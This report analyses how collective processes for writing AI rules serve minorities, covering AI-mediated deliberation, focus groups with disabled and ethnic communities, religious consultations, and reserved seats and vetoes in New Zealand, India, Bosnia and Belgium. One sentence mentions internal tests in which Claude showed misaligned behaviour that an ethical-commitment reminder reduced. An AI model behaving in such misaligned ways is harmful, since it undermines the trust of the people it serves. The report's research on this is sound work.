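*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases. They also rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions with one another. The pattern was the same in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

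The statements gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers before the critiques, but tended to give the minority more than its share afterward, according to a review of the experiment, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). This may be because people who are happy with a draft have little to say about it, while people who feel left out explain what is missing. If so, the critiques recorded some of the intensity that an approval vote loses.

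However, this comparison is between two stages of the same process. The AI's statements and those of human mediators did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position, though the AI's presented the majority position better. The advantage for minorities may therefore come more from the round of critiques than from the AI, and a human editor who asked for objections might achieve a similar result.

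The minorities here are also large relative to their groups. In a group of five, a minority is either two people (40 percent) or one (20 percent), so little can be inferred from the result about 20 blind people among 1,000, who make up only 2 percent.

A minority's opinion can gain weight in a group statement without the minority winning any concession. The researchers measured weight by comparing the meaning of the statement with the meaning of each person's opinion. A sentence such as "some members worry about access for blind people" would bring the statement closer to the minority's view, but it contains no instruction for an AI model. Revision can produce concessions. For example, one critique from a blind participant could turn the speed rule into a version that keeps image descriptions for users who need them. The majority would lose almost nothing, and nobody could reach this version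 by voting only on the original wording.

### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

Much of the criticism concerns the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Volpe points out that Habermas himself doesn't say deliberation should be steered towards consensus. This matters for minorities because a fall in disagreement counts as a success in the experiment. That result is less welcome if outnumbered members have just stopped arguing than if people have persuaded one another.

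The same paper reports Palomo Hernández's point that the training data, the target and the way of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also argue that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions and weaken the organisations that stand between citizens and government. The point about organisations seems especially relevant to small groups, because such an organisation may be their most effective way to be heard. However, many individuals have no organisation that represents them well.

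The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the statistics are sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Participants in the Habermas Machine write to a mediator, but they might learn more about a disabled member's needs by talking to that member.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study of how information about AI-enabled deliberation affects participation, and concludes that some groups can be much less willing to accept an AI mediator. That study didn't show people any AI output, so experience might change their minds. But a round of critiques can't help people who don't take part. Tessler and colleagues also warn that AI-assisted deliberation has risks and that fair and inclusive debate depends on who the users are.

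The experiment's data are public, so other researchers can check the result on minority weight. No independent replication with new participants seems to have appeared yet.

### Small, unnamed and outvoted groups

| Procedure | If the group is small | If nobody names it beforehand | If its demand conflicts with the majority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-share list (Fish and colleagues) | It has no claim below the quota, which was 20 out of 100 | This makes no difference | The list can include it, even next to its opposite |
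| AI guidelines (Konya and colleagues, 2023) | The organisers merge it into a group of at least 100 | It has no separate effect on the score | It fails at the first stage, but experts or later participants can propose it again |
| Peace dialogue (Konya and colleagues, 2025) | It can block as effectively as a large one, if the organisers name it | It votes as part of a larger side | It can be a red line, but not a joint statement |
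| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | One person can write a critique | This makes no difference | The final statement may mention it or find a compromise |

The equal-share list is the only one of the four that lets a large enough minority include a rule that most people reject. As with justified representation, the list could then include a hostile group's rule, or two rules that contradict each other.

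In the peace dialogue, naming Palestinian citizens of Israel as a group gave them their own round and a veto, whereas in the 2023 project, naming a group mostly just added a line to a table of results. A separate round would probably help disabled participants more than a veto, because they could agree on a few well-worded demands before the general vote. They would still need everybody else's approval to get those demands onto the list.

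The Habermas Machine works best for small minorities when their members are in the group, and in a large consultation most groups usually wouldn't include them. Suppose an organiser divides 1,000 people at random into 200 groups of five. If 100 of the 1,000 are disabled, about 59 percent of the groups would have no disabled member. If 20 are blind, about 90 percent would have no blind member. Perhaps 20 of the 200 resulting statements would have benefited from a blind person's critique. The organiser would then need a rule for choosing among the statements. If that rule were bridging, whether the accessible version was chosen would again depend on how many other groups liked it.

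A single large group would avoid this problem but make bland statements more likely. In Fish and colleagues' work, GPT-4 wrote its blandest statements when it had to satisfy many people at once. The Habermas Machine aims for high approval from the whole group, which could have the same effect. Newer models may handle this better, but a more capable model with the same aim would still gain little approval by mentioning something that matters to 2 percent of the group.

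### What participants reported

Most of the main results in these four projects are participants' own reports of how well a statement captured their opinion, whether they supported a policy or agreed with a demand, or which of two statements they preferred. These answers are good evidence that people found a result acceptable. They don't show that an AI model trained on it would serve anyone better, and none of the four projects trained a model to find out. The result on minority weight in the Habermas Machine comes instead from an analysis of texts, and the scores for word budgets come from a model's predictions.

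These percentages are not a valid basis for ranking the procedures. The 93 percent for the chatbot list, the 75 to 81 percent for the AI guidelines and the 84 percent or more for the peacebuilders' statements come from different questions about different subjects. The Habermas Machine experiment compared the machine with human mediators, not with a bridging score. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to bridging or an alternative and then compared how minorities fared.

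An organiser could run such a trial without much difficulty by collecting one set of statements, producing one list by GAC and another by equal shares, and showing each to a random half of a new sample. A representative sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2 percent of the population, or ten for each list, so the organiser would have to heavily oversample disabled and religious participants. Each of these participants could write down the rule they most wanted before seeing a list. The organiser could then count how many found that rule on it, which is a more demanding test than asking whether they were satisfied.

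## What disabled, religious and marginalised participants say when asked directly

Participants in a sample of the general population can't vote for a demand that none of them raises. A representative sample of 1,000 might include 20 blind people. If each of them has a one-in-twenty chance of proposing a rule about screen readers, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them will. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking such groups directly what they want from an AI model.

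### Rules from four US communities

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held online focus groups for *STELA* (2024) with women and with Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants in the United States. They ran two groups for each community between December 2022 and March 2023, with 44 participants in all.

Experts on hate speech against each community listed common themes, such as the suggestion that Latinos are in the country illegally. The researchers used a language model to generate chatbot conversations on these themes and picked ambiguous ones. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. In the first session for each community, the moderator also asked what was missing, and the researchers incorporated the answers into the second session.

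Two researchers then turned the comments into 38 rules. For example, when a participant said that a reply seemed judgmental and mean, the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental towards the user. They included a rule even if only one of them had noted it. They merged rules that had come up in several sessions, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to what participants had said.

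Nobody voted on the list, so one participant's comment could become a rule without anyone else's support. This gave participants much more power to add a rule than bridging does. But they could not block a rule, and the researchers chose both the examples and the final wording.

Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules into ten categories and compared them with the rules developers had written for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows six of the categories.

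| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |

The communities asked for balanced, well-sourced answers that don't make assumptions about the user, while the developers focused on preventing harm. Human rights and existential risk, which appear in some of the developers' rules, never came up in the focus groups.

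Some of this contrast comes from the method. The examples all concerned harmful speech about the participants' own communities, so they gave people little reason to mention existential risk. The labels matter too, because a rule against prejudice could count as "impartial" in one list and a rule against discrimination as "rights-respecting" in another. There was also no comparison group. The American public's 2023 constitution emphasised impartiality more than Anthropic's did, so part of the difference may be between developers and the public in general.

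Each of the more distinctive rules came from only one community. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens". African American participants said it should not infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants objected to language that denigrates a group's customs.

The transcripts also show why participants wanted rules that sound general. In one example, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry disqualified him from a scholarship for underprivileged students. A participant worried that a hasty answer like this could put someone off higher education altogether. In another, the chatbot attributed the digital divide to socio-economic factors, and a participant replied that states don't provide the same services to Black schools. A vote on "AI should be accurate" would count both participants as agreeing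 without recording what each meant by it.

### What disabled people object to

Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups with 56 disabled people for *I wouldn't say offensive but*. Disabled people were not one of the four communities in the later STELA study. The participants included 20 blind people and 19 with mobility difficulties. Each group asked a chatbot for stories about disabled people doing ordinary things, then questioned it about its answers.

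In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought two new legs. Participants objected that disabled characters were passive, wanted to be "fixed" and won praise for everyday tasks, but they rarely called such stories offensive. They also found factual mistakes, such as the claim that a wheelchair user couldn't play basketball.

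The participants wanted disabled characters who make their own decisions, a wider range of disabilities than wheelchair use, and correct details, such as a white cane instead of a "stick". They suggested training the model on advocacy work and reliable sources. Some wanted the chatbot to ask users questions, because correcting it was tiring.

A general rule against toxic content would have caught little of this. When asked in a follow-up survey whether replies were toxic, hateful or insulting, participants found the stronger terms too crude and proposed 33 alternatives, including "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy".

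The chatbot is several generations old, so its stories are weak evidence about current models, but later research supports the complaint about range. Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, tested 17 models on questions about accessibility and found that they often covered vision, hearing and mobility but gave less help with speech, developmental and mental health disabilities. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) warns that attempts to remove bias can lead models to idealise disabled people and leave out their difficulties. A broad rule to be positive about disability could therefore encourage the kind of stories that the 2023 participants disliked.

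Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments (comments that demean disabled people) and 25 others. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate a selection, and four language models to rate all 200. The models often missed the harm in well-meant remarks. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 out of 10 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

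The opposite error, rating a comment as more ableist than disabled people do, could silence them. One comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave the comment an ableism score of 1.33 because it was defending people, but Claude gave it 6.6. A model that used such scores to moderate a forum might remove a disabled person's complaint about abuse.

Another 40 disabled participants reviewed the models' explanations and found them generic and often judgmental. They wanted explanations of why a remark hurts that would teach the person who made it. Models may already be improving at this. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language as much as with those of trained members of the disability community.

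Disabled people also have an unusually large stake in how models behave. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes them as early and intensive users and cites studies of blind people who rely on models for information and autistic workers who use them to help with communication.

Inside companies, two teams can each leave these concerns to the other. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there*, Moharana, Buehler and Tibdewal (2025) point out that some harms from generative AI don't fit existing accessibility categories. Those categories cover an answer that a screen reader can't parse, but not a story that portrays a wheelchair user as helpless. The 2023 public consultation had the opposite problem, because moderators removed requests about what the product could do.

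### Consultations with religious groups

Evidence from religious communities is more limited. Much of it comes from meetings that AI companies attended in 2026, and the published accounts contain more detail about who came than about what they asked for.

*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It doesn't name the groups, so readers can't tell whether any were Indigenous. It lists legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions for later talks, but no disability organisations.

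About 15 religious thinkers attended meetings in late March, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. A meeting in late April included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, thought the company was sincere, but said there was "a question of what do we do with this information".

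These talks also had a different purpose from STELA's. Anthropic mainly wanted to know how good character forms, and hoped the answers would help it shape Claude. One session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments before acting. Anthropic says this markedly reduced misaligned behaviour in several internal tests, though it hasn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing. The result may benefit everyone, but we can't learn from it what a Sikh or an Orthodox Jewish user needs from the model.

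A Geneva-based interfaith organisation arranged the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, and Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives. The covenant's backers hope companies will eventually follow a shared set of principles drawn from many faiths. The Indian Express' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint bodies among those present. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended, said religious communities "see priorities differently". Gizmodo noted that the Associated Press report of the meeting includes no instructions from the religious leaders.

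In The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence calls such meetings "at best a distraction" from questions of regulation and power. Her objection is hard to assess because outsiders cannot compare what participants requested with what the companies changed.

A shared list of principles could also repeat the problem with bridging. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026) reports that Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought, worries that AI will mix traditions until their distinctive features disappear. In the same article, the anthropologist Webb Keane argues that treating religion as a source of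 extractable rules suits scriptural faiths, especially the Abrahamic ones, and distorts others. If he is right, some traditions lose part of their content when an organiser asks their followers for short statements, before anybody votes.

### Which demands would survive a bridging vote

The table sorts some of these demands by how the general public would probably react. The sorting is inference, because nobody has put these statements to a general vote. The religious row rewords public statements by religious bodies and scholars as rules, because the consultations published no list of demands.

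| Source | The public would probably endorse | The public would probably find irrelevant | Much of the public would probably oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELA communities | Support factual claims with reliable sources | Don't infer race from skin colour | Don't call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens" |
| Disabled participants | Don't portray disabled people as helpless | Describe aids such as white canes correctly | Don't praise disabled people for everyday tasks |
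| Religious sources | Explain each tradition without blending it with others | Don't present AI as a substitute for divine inspiration | No example in the published accounts |

The demand about inspiration comes from the handbook of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which gives members guidance on using AI. Religious people may still want controversial things, even though the cell is empty. For example, a believer might want the model to treat her faith's teaching on marriage as authoritative when advising her, and many voters would object.

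Some indirect voting evidence supports the first column. The 2023 public constitution kept a general principle on disability, along with several on honesty and reliability. Phutane and colleagues found that non-disabled people recognised most of the harm that disabled people saw. On a ten-point scale for ableism, non-disabled people gave the ableist comments an average of 6.19, while disabled people gave them 7.15. The two groups gave the other comments almost identical scores. The averages for the ableist comments combine threats and slurs with clumsy compliments, however, and the gap may be larger for the compliments. Disabled participants in the 2023 focus groups thought that non-disabled people enjoyed inspirational stories, which is why the last column includes a rule against inspirational praise.

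The closest evidence for the last column is that the 2023 list has no counterpart to any of the three seed statements about disadvantaged groups. A rule about the words "illegal aliens" would probably divide people along party lines even more sharply.

Only demands in the first column do well under bridging. If 60 percent of each of two opinion groups agree with the rule about white canes and everyone else passes, its GAC score is 0.36, half the 2023 cut-off, although nobody opposes it. The rule about immigrants scores 0.32 if 90 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other support it. Because the scores are almost the same, an organiser who looked only at the ranking would miss that the first rule would not burden other users, while the second would require the developer to take a side.

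Wording a demand more generally can sometimes keep it from being lost in aggregation. Under STELA's merged rule, the chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity unless the user has stated it. This largely covers the request about skin colour and would probably be popular, but it wouldn't apply to a photograph of someone else. A general rule to respect disabled people would be even less help with the demand about the white cane, because a model could be respectful and still get the details wrong.

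### How much a few participants can establish

With 9 to 12 people from each community, STELA could easily have missed some views. If one in ten Latinos holds a particular view, there is a 39 percent chance that none of the nine Latino participants shared it. Bergman and colleagues accept that their rules have gaps, but say they wanted detailed insights that other researchers could check and extend. They don't expect the exact views to recur, but think the main themes might, particularly those that several groups shared.

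A small sample is reasonable when the aim is to discover what people might want. One blind person can alert a developer to an unnoticed problem, but learning whether most blind people want the same solution takes a larger sample. Even in the study by Phutane and colleagues, the 130 disabled raters provided only six or seven ratings per comment on average, and 134 of the 170 disabled participants, counting reviewers, described themselves as white.

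People within these groups often disagree. Participants in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of filters for ableist content, differed over whether to say "disabled people" or "people with disabilities". Many doubted that AI could identify ableism when disabled people don't agree on what it is. They also feared that filters would block disabled creators. In Phutane and colleagues' study, one participant welcomed questions from people who sincerely wanted to understand disability, while another was furious at a question about how wheelchair users urinate. Phutane and Vashistha's *Disability Across Cultures* found that disabled people in India and the United States judged ableism differently.

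A study's design can hide such differences. Gadiraju and colleagues sometimes put three blind or three deaf people in the same session, partly because they needed interpreters and captions. They acknowledge that more mixed groups could have brought out conflicting needs. But the same themes appeared whoever was in the group, and people could talk to others who shared their experience. A developer could hold both mixed and separate sessions, as the organisers of the Israeli and Palestinian dialogue did.

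The concerns of different minorities sometimes conflict. One comment in Phutane and colleagues' collection was a prayer that God would take away someone's wheelchair. Gemini labelled it extremely malicious, but a disabled participant thought that people who say this may not realise that some injuries and illnesses are permanent. If a religious user asked a model to write such a prayer for a friend, a rule against suggesting that disabled people need to be fixed would conflict with a rule to help people practise their faith. Asking each community separately wouldn't settle which rule should prevail.

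The risk of treating a few people as spokespeople is greater when a company chooses whom to invite. Scientific American reports that one of the thinkers who met Anthropic was invited through a friend of a friend. Clergy and theologians may know a tradition well, but ordinary believers may want different things from a chatbot. Deciding which religions to invite also requires judgement. The religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa says in The Korea Times that people who practised what we call Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Any plan to reserve places for groups faces the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which groups exist and who belongs to them.

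Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by not breaking the votes down by demographic group. Bergman and colleagues took the opposite risk but tried to limit it by keeping participants' own explanations and presenting the rules as a first version that other communities could add to. Bergman and colleagues leave open how many groups a developer would have to consult and how it should choose between conflicting rules.

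Bergman and colleagues also concede that people's preferences aren't always ethical, whichever community they belong to. Outside experts reviewed the full STELA list against legal standards and human rights principles and found some tensions. The researchers left the published rules as the participants' comments had shaped them, but they think developers may sometimes have to defer to experts. Those experts could protect one minority from another's demands, but they could also remove a demand they had failed to understand.

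## Reserved seats and group vetoes in political institutions, and their use for AI rules

A developer can consult a group and still ignore what its members want. Some countries give particular groups reserved seats in a legislature, or a right to block laws that harm them. No AI developer appears to have done either for its constitution, so most of the evidence comes from politics.

### The case for group representation

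The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made an influential case for group representation in 1990. She argued that a public which treats everyone identically still doesn't hear everyone equally, because privileged people are used to being listened to and tend to mistake their own perspective for a neutral one. She wanted democracies to give oppressed or disadvantaged groups

- money and other support, so that members can organise and work out what they want,
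- a way to make policy proposals, with decision-makers obliged to show that they have taken the group's perspective into account, and
- a veto over policies that affect the group directly, such as reproductive policy for women or land use on American Indian reservations.

Young restricted these rights to social groups, whose members share practices or a way of life. An ideological group such as the Nazis would have no claim to them. The voting methods in earlier sections can't distinguish these two kinds of group. Young also rejected strict proportionality, which might leave American Indians with no seats in a national body.

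Her scheme gives a group more power to block a policy than to get one adopted. The group's veto is final, but decision-makers can consider its proposal carefully and still reject it. Blind users who want a new rule would be guaranteed only that decision-makers consider it.

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gave a more conditional answer. She thinks that disadvantaged groups gain most from having their own members as representatives in four situations:

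- They distrust outsiders too much to communicate well with them.
- Their interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has fully worked them out yet.
- Others have long treated them as unfit to rule.
- Past discrimination has left them with little faith in the government.

The second situation fits AI accessibility well. Few people have thought about what a blind person needs from an AI agent that books her travel, whereas political parties have had decades to take positions on tax. Someone with similar experience is more likely to notice a problem that isn't yet on anyone's agenda.

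Mansbridge also distinguishes between voting and discussion. A right-handed politician can represent left-handers well when voting if they will remove her for ignoring them. But in a discussion about the design of surgical instruments, a left-handed member has an advantage because she knows what to raise. One such member is enough in principle, but Mansbridge expects disadvantaged groups to want seats in proportion to their numbers, so that their representatives can develop ideas together, sit on several committees and express disagreements within the group.

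### Objections to it

According to Mansbridge, the greatest drawback is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity. This assumption can hide minorities inside the group. She points out that feminist organisations appealing to "sisterhood" mostly reflected the concerns of white middle-class women. Similarly, a wheelchair user in a seat reserved for disabled people might know little about what deaf people need.

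Critics also doubt that there is any principled way to choose the groups. Mansbridge quotes two who asked in 1981 whether left-handers, redheads and Lithuanians should have representatives too. Her test is whether the group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members think they can represent themselves adequately, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately made that difficult or illegal. A group that meets all three conditions is a good candidate for special representation until the barriers disappear. The test is a workable answer to the point about redheads, but somebody still has to judge the evidence.

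A third complaint is that group claims divide the public into self-interested camps. Young later replied in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that such claims often help people communicate about justice. Mansbridge is more worried about vetoes. She accepts that having a veto can lead a group to cooperate when it otherwise wouldn't, but warns that vetoes favour the status quo. Giving vetoes only to disadvantaged groups, as Young proposed, again requires someone to decide which groups qualify.

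Mansbridge (2023), in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, is more favourable to some quotas than she was in 1999, citing research on women in wealthy democracies. She also accepts that a treaty giving a group the right to representation should override her conditions if it doesn't violate human rights, especially for Indigenous peoples who have suffered a long injustice. She was replying to two scholars who write about New Zealand.

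### New Zealand's Māori seats

New Zealand has had reserved electorates for Māori, its Indigenous people, since 1867 (*Indigenous representational choices*, 2025). Voters of Māori descent choose between a Māori roll and the general roll. The seven Māori electorates cover the same territory as the 65 general ones (Vowles and Gibbons, *Representation, identity and indigeneity*, 2023). The number of Māori seats now depends on how many people choose the Māori roll (The Spinoff, *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?*). But until the 1990s the law fixed it at four regardless of the size of the Māori population, so it capped the number of reserved seats as well as guaranteeing them.

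Many Māori don't use the separate roll. In the election of November 2026, more than 241,000 people voted in the Māori electorates, a turnout of 72.9 percent, which implies that about 331,000 people were on the Māori roll. Te Ao Māori News' *LIVE* (2026) reports 604,188 Māori voters across both rolls, so about 55 percent of them were on the Māori roll.

Opponents argue that Māori no longer need the seats. People of Māori descent make up 26 percent of the new Parliament but 17 percent of the population, according to RNZ's *Former Te Pāti Māori co-leader Te Ururoa Flavell slams ACT’s Māori seats* (2026). Willie Jackson, a Labour MP, answers that MPs elected from party lists "don't necessarily answer to Māori". This distinction would also matter at an AI company, which may employ many disabled people who answer to their managers and not to disabled users.

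The effect of New Zealand's Māori seats on policy is hard to measure because there is no otherwise identical country without them to compare. Turnout in the Māori electorates rose from 68 percent in 2023, but the seats can't explain the increase because they existed both before and after it.

The 2026 result shows how reserved seats can affect the balance of power. New Zealanders have one vote for a local candidate and one for a party. The party vote is meant to set each party's share of Parliament, but a party that wins more electorates than its share keeps the extra seats, and Parliament grows. Te Pāti Māori, the Māori party, asked supporters to give their party vote to its allies. It won five electorates, which gave it four extra seats. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori voters halted Government’s trajectory, says Debbie Ngarewa-Packer* (2026) reports that the governing coalition finished with 65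 of 130 seats, one short of a majority.

Without those four seats, the coalition would have held 65 of 126, a majority. But the National Party, which leads the coalition, also had six extra seats (Jones, 2026, *The Māori seats aren't the problem with MMP*). If neither party had kept its extra seats, the coalition would have held 59 of 120 and again missed a majority. The problem therefore lies more in the rule for extra seats than in the Māori electorates.

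Two parties in the coalition nevertheless want to put the Māori seats to a vote. NZ First has a bill ready for a binding referendum, and ACT's leader says his party may seek one in coalition talks (Te Ao Māori News, *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom*, 2026). ACT's leader argues that the separate roll "creates inherent division", while Te Pāti Māori says the seats help the Crown meet its obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi (RNZ, *ACT eyes referendum on abolishing Māori seats in coalition talks*, 2026). Parliament can abolish the seats by an ordinary majority, because the law that protects some other electoral provisions from simple repeal doesn't cover them.

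### Reserved places in India

India provides better causal evidence. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserves the post of village council head for women in a third of councils, which are chosen almost at random. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), the economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 reserved and unreserved councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan.

Women in both states complained about drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal, villages under reserved councils had about 24 new or repaired water facilities on average, compared with 15 elsewhere. In Rajasthan the figures were 7.3 and 4.7. Roads are an even better test, because women complained about them more than men did in West Bengal but less in Rajasthan. Reserved councils invested more in roads than other councils did in West Bengal, and less in Rajasthan. Women leaders apparently acted on what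 local women wanted.

The results for castes are less encouraging. India also reserves seats in state assemblies for Scheduled Castes, the groups it once classed as untouchable. Rohini Pande (2003) found that reservation for disadvantaged castes and tribes increased the resources that states directed to them. But Francesca Jensenius, in *Development from Representation?* (2015), compared similar constituencies from a set of more than 3,100 and found that 30 years of Scheduled Caste quotas had no detectable local effect on development or on redistribution to those castes.

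One likely reason is that only Scheduled Caste candidates can stand in these constituencies, but most voters belong to other castes, so the winner needs their support. In a Māori electorate, by contrast, the voters are Māori.

Control over the budget may also matter, since a council head has much more of it than a single member of a state assembly. But budget control isn't enough by itself. Thad Dunning and Janhavi Nilekani (2013) studied council presidencies reserved for marginalised castes and tribes in three states and found only weak effects on who received benefits. They suggest this is because party ties connect people of different castes. A reserved place therefore gives a group a chance to raise its concerns, and its value depends on who chooses the holder and what she can decide.

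### Vetoes in Bosnia and delays in Belgium

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution came out of the peace agreement that ended the war of 1992–95. The upper house has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Three of the five delegates from any of these peoples can declare a proposal destructive of their people's "vital interest". The proposal then passes only if a majority of the voting delegates from each people supports it.

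If a majority of another people's delegates object to the declaration, a commission with one member from each people has five days to find a solution. If it fails, the Constitutional Court reviews the matter. The state constitution doesn't define a vital interest, so the limits of the veto depend on this process.

Delegates in Bosnia have rarely used the vital-interest procedure. Far more bills have failed under a separate rule that lets two-thirds of the members from either of the country's two territorial units block a decision without claiming that a vital interest is at stake. Bosnia's deadlocks are therefore stronger evidence against an unrestricted veto than against a limited one. They don't settle the case against either, because the parties in parliament had recently been on opposite sides of a war, and politicians who had a veto that was easier to use had little need for the limited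 one.

The Bosnian system was designed to protect three large groups, but it also shut out smaller groups that its rules don't name. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, couldn't stand for the upper house or the presidency because they belonged to none of the three peoples. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discriminatory, but more than a decade later Bosnia's politicians had still not changed the constitution.

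Belgium's alarm-bell procedure, introduced in 1970, is milder. Three-quarters of the members of either language group in a house of parliament can declare in a signed motion that a bill may gravely damage relations between the communities. Parliament then suspends the bill, and the cabinet has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion. Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers. After the cabinet responds, parliament votes on its opinion or on the bill, which may have been amended. A language group can use the procedure only once per bill, and not for budgets.

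Politicians have used the alarm bell only twice, in 1985 and 2010. In 2010, French speakers objected to a bill to split a bilingual electoral district around Brussels. The government had already collapsed over the dispute, and parliament dissolved soon afterwards. The parties split the district in 2012 as part of a negotiated settlement. The threat of the alarm bell may be enough to make politicians compromise earlier, or the procedure may add little because both communities already have equal numbers in the cabinet. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. The German-speaking community, which is less than 1 percent of the population, has no language group in the national parliament and can't use the procedure.

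### Four designs for AI rules

The AI proposal closest to reserved seats is *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues. It covers classifiers, such as software that labels comments as toxic, rather than AI constitutions. The developer decides which groups should sit on a "jury" and in what proportions, perhaps giving extra places to women and Black people because they are often targets of harassment. A model then predicts how people from those groups would label each comment. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14 percent of the results. But the jurors' votes are predicted from past labels, so the people they represent can't raise a new issue.

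The closest existing practice to a group veto is the Remesh score, which lets any group the organiser has named block any number of statements. The four designs below are hypothetical adaptations of the political institutions to AI rules. Each uses the earlier example of 1,000 voters, 100 of them disabled. Most voters still ignore the access rule, which concerns screen readers, and support the speed rule, which drops image descriptions.

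**Places on a drafting panel.** Suppose a panel of 12 chooses the final rules by majority vote after the public has voted, and disabled participants elect two of its members. These two can propose the access rule, but they need five more votes to pass it. They have a reasonable chance, since most people who didn't support the rule had no objection to it. To stop the speed rule, they need four other members to vote against it. If the company chose the two members instead, they would depend on it much as India's reserved legislators depend on voters from other castes.

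A panel could also let them speak but not vote. Politicians in Auckland are arguing over this choice. The city has a Māori board whose members vote on council committees, and the ACT party would keep the board but take away those votes.

If the list is limited to ten principles, disabled participants could vote among themselves to fill one of the places. This guarantees that the access rule is included, but it doesn't remove the speed rule. The model would then have to work with screen readers and also leave out the descriptions they need, so the developer would have to decide which rule takes priority. Always favoring the reserved principle would make it a veto over every rule that conflicts with it, but the principle would achieve little if it always gave way.

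New Zealand's old limit of four seats shows the risk of capping a group's representation. A popular general principle about respecting disabled people shouldn't count as filling the reserved place. Otherwise, the public could fill it with something vague before disabled participants had a say.

**A veto over rules that affect the group.** Disabled participants could elect delegates with the power to reject any rule that directly affects disabled people. The delegates could stop the speed rule but couldn't add the access rule. They could use this veto any number of times, but only on rules that directly affect disabled people, whereas the proportional veto gives a group a limited number of blocks on any subject.

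The speed rule never mentions disability, so a veto that covered only rules about disabled people would miss it. A veto over every rule with some effect on them would cover almost the whole constitution. An independent reviewer could ask whether a rule makes the product substantially harder for members of the group to use. The speed rule clearly does. A rule that answers should be short probably doesn't, although people with some cognitive disabilities might disagree about which answers are easiest to follow.

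Three-quarters of the disabled delegates could suspend a rule for 30 days. In that time, the developer would have to amend the rule or publish its reasons for keeping it. The developer could fix the speed rule by adding an exception for users who need image descriptions, but it could also keep the rule unchanged.

The Belgian version would not help with the access rule, because when a rule is missing there is no bill to suspend. An organiser could extend the procedure to omissions by letting delegates submit a missing rule and requiring the developer to adopt it or explain publicly why not. This resembles the second part of Young's scheme and would put very little burden on the developer.

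| Design | Closest political model | Access rule | Speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 12 panel places | Reserved seats in New Zealand and India | Added if five other members agree | Stopped if four other members agree |
| One reserved principle | No exact model | Added | Not stopped |
| Veto over rules that affect the group | Bosnia's vital interest procedure | Not added | Stopped, if the reviewer finds that it affects the group |
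| Delay with reasons | Belgium's alarm bell | Added only if the procedure covers omissions and the developer agrees | Delayed, and stopped only if the developer agrees |

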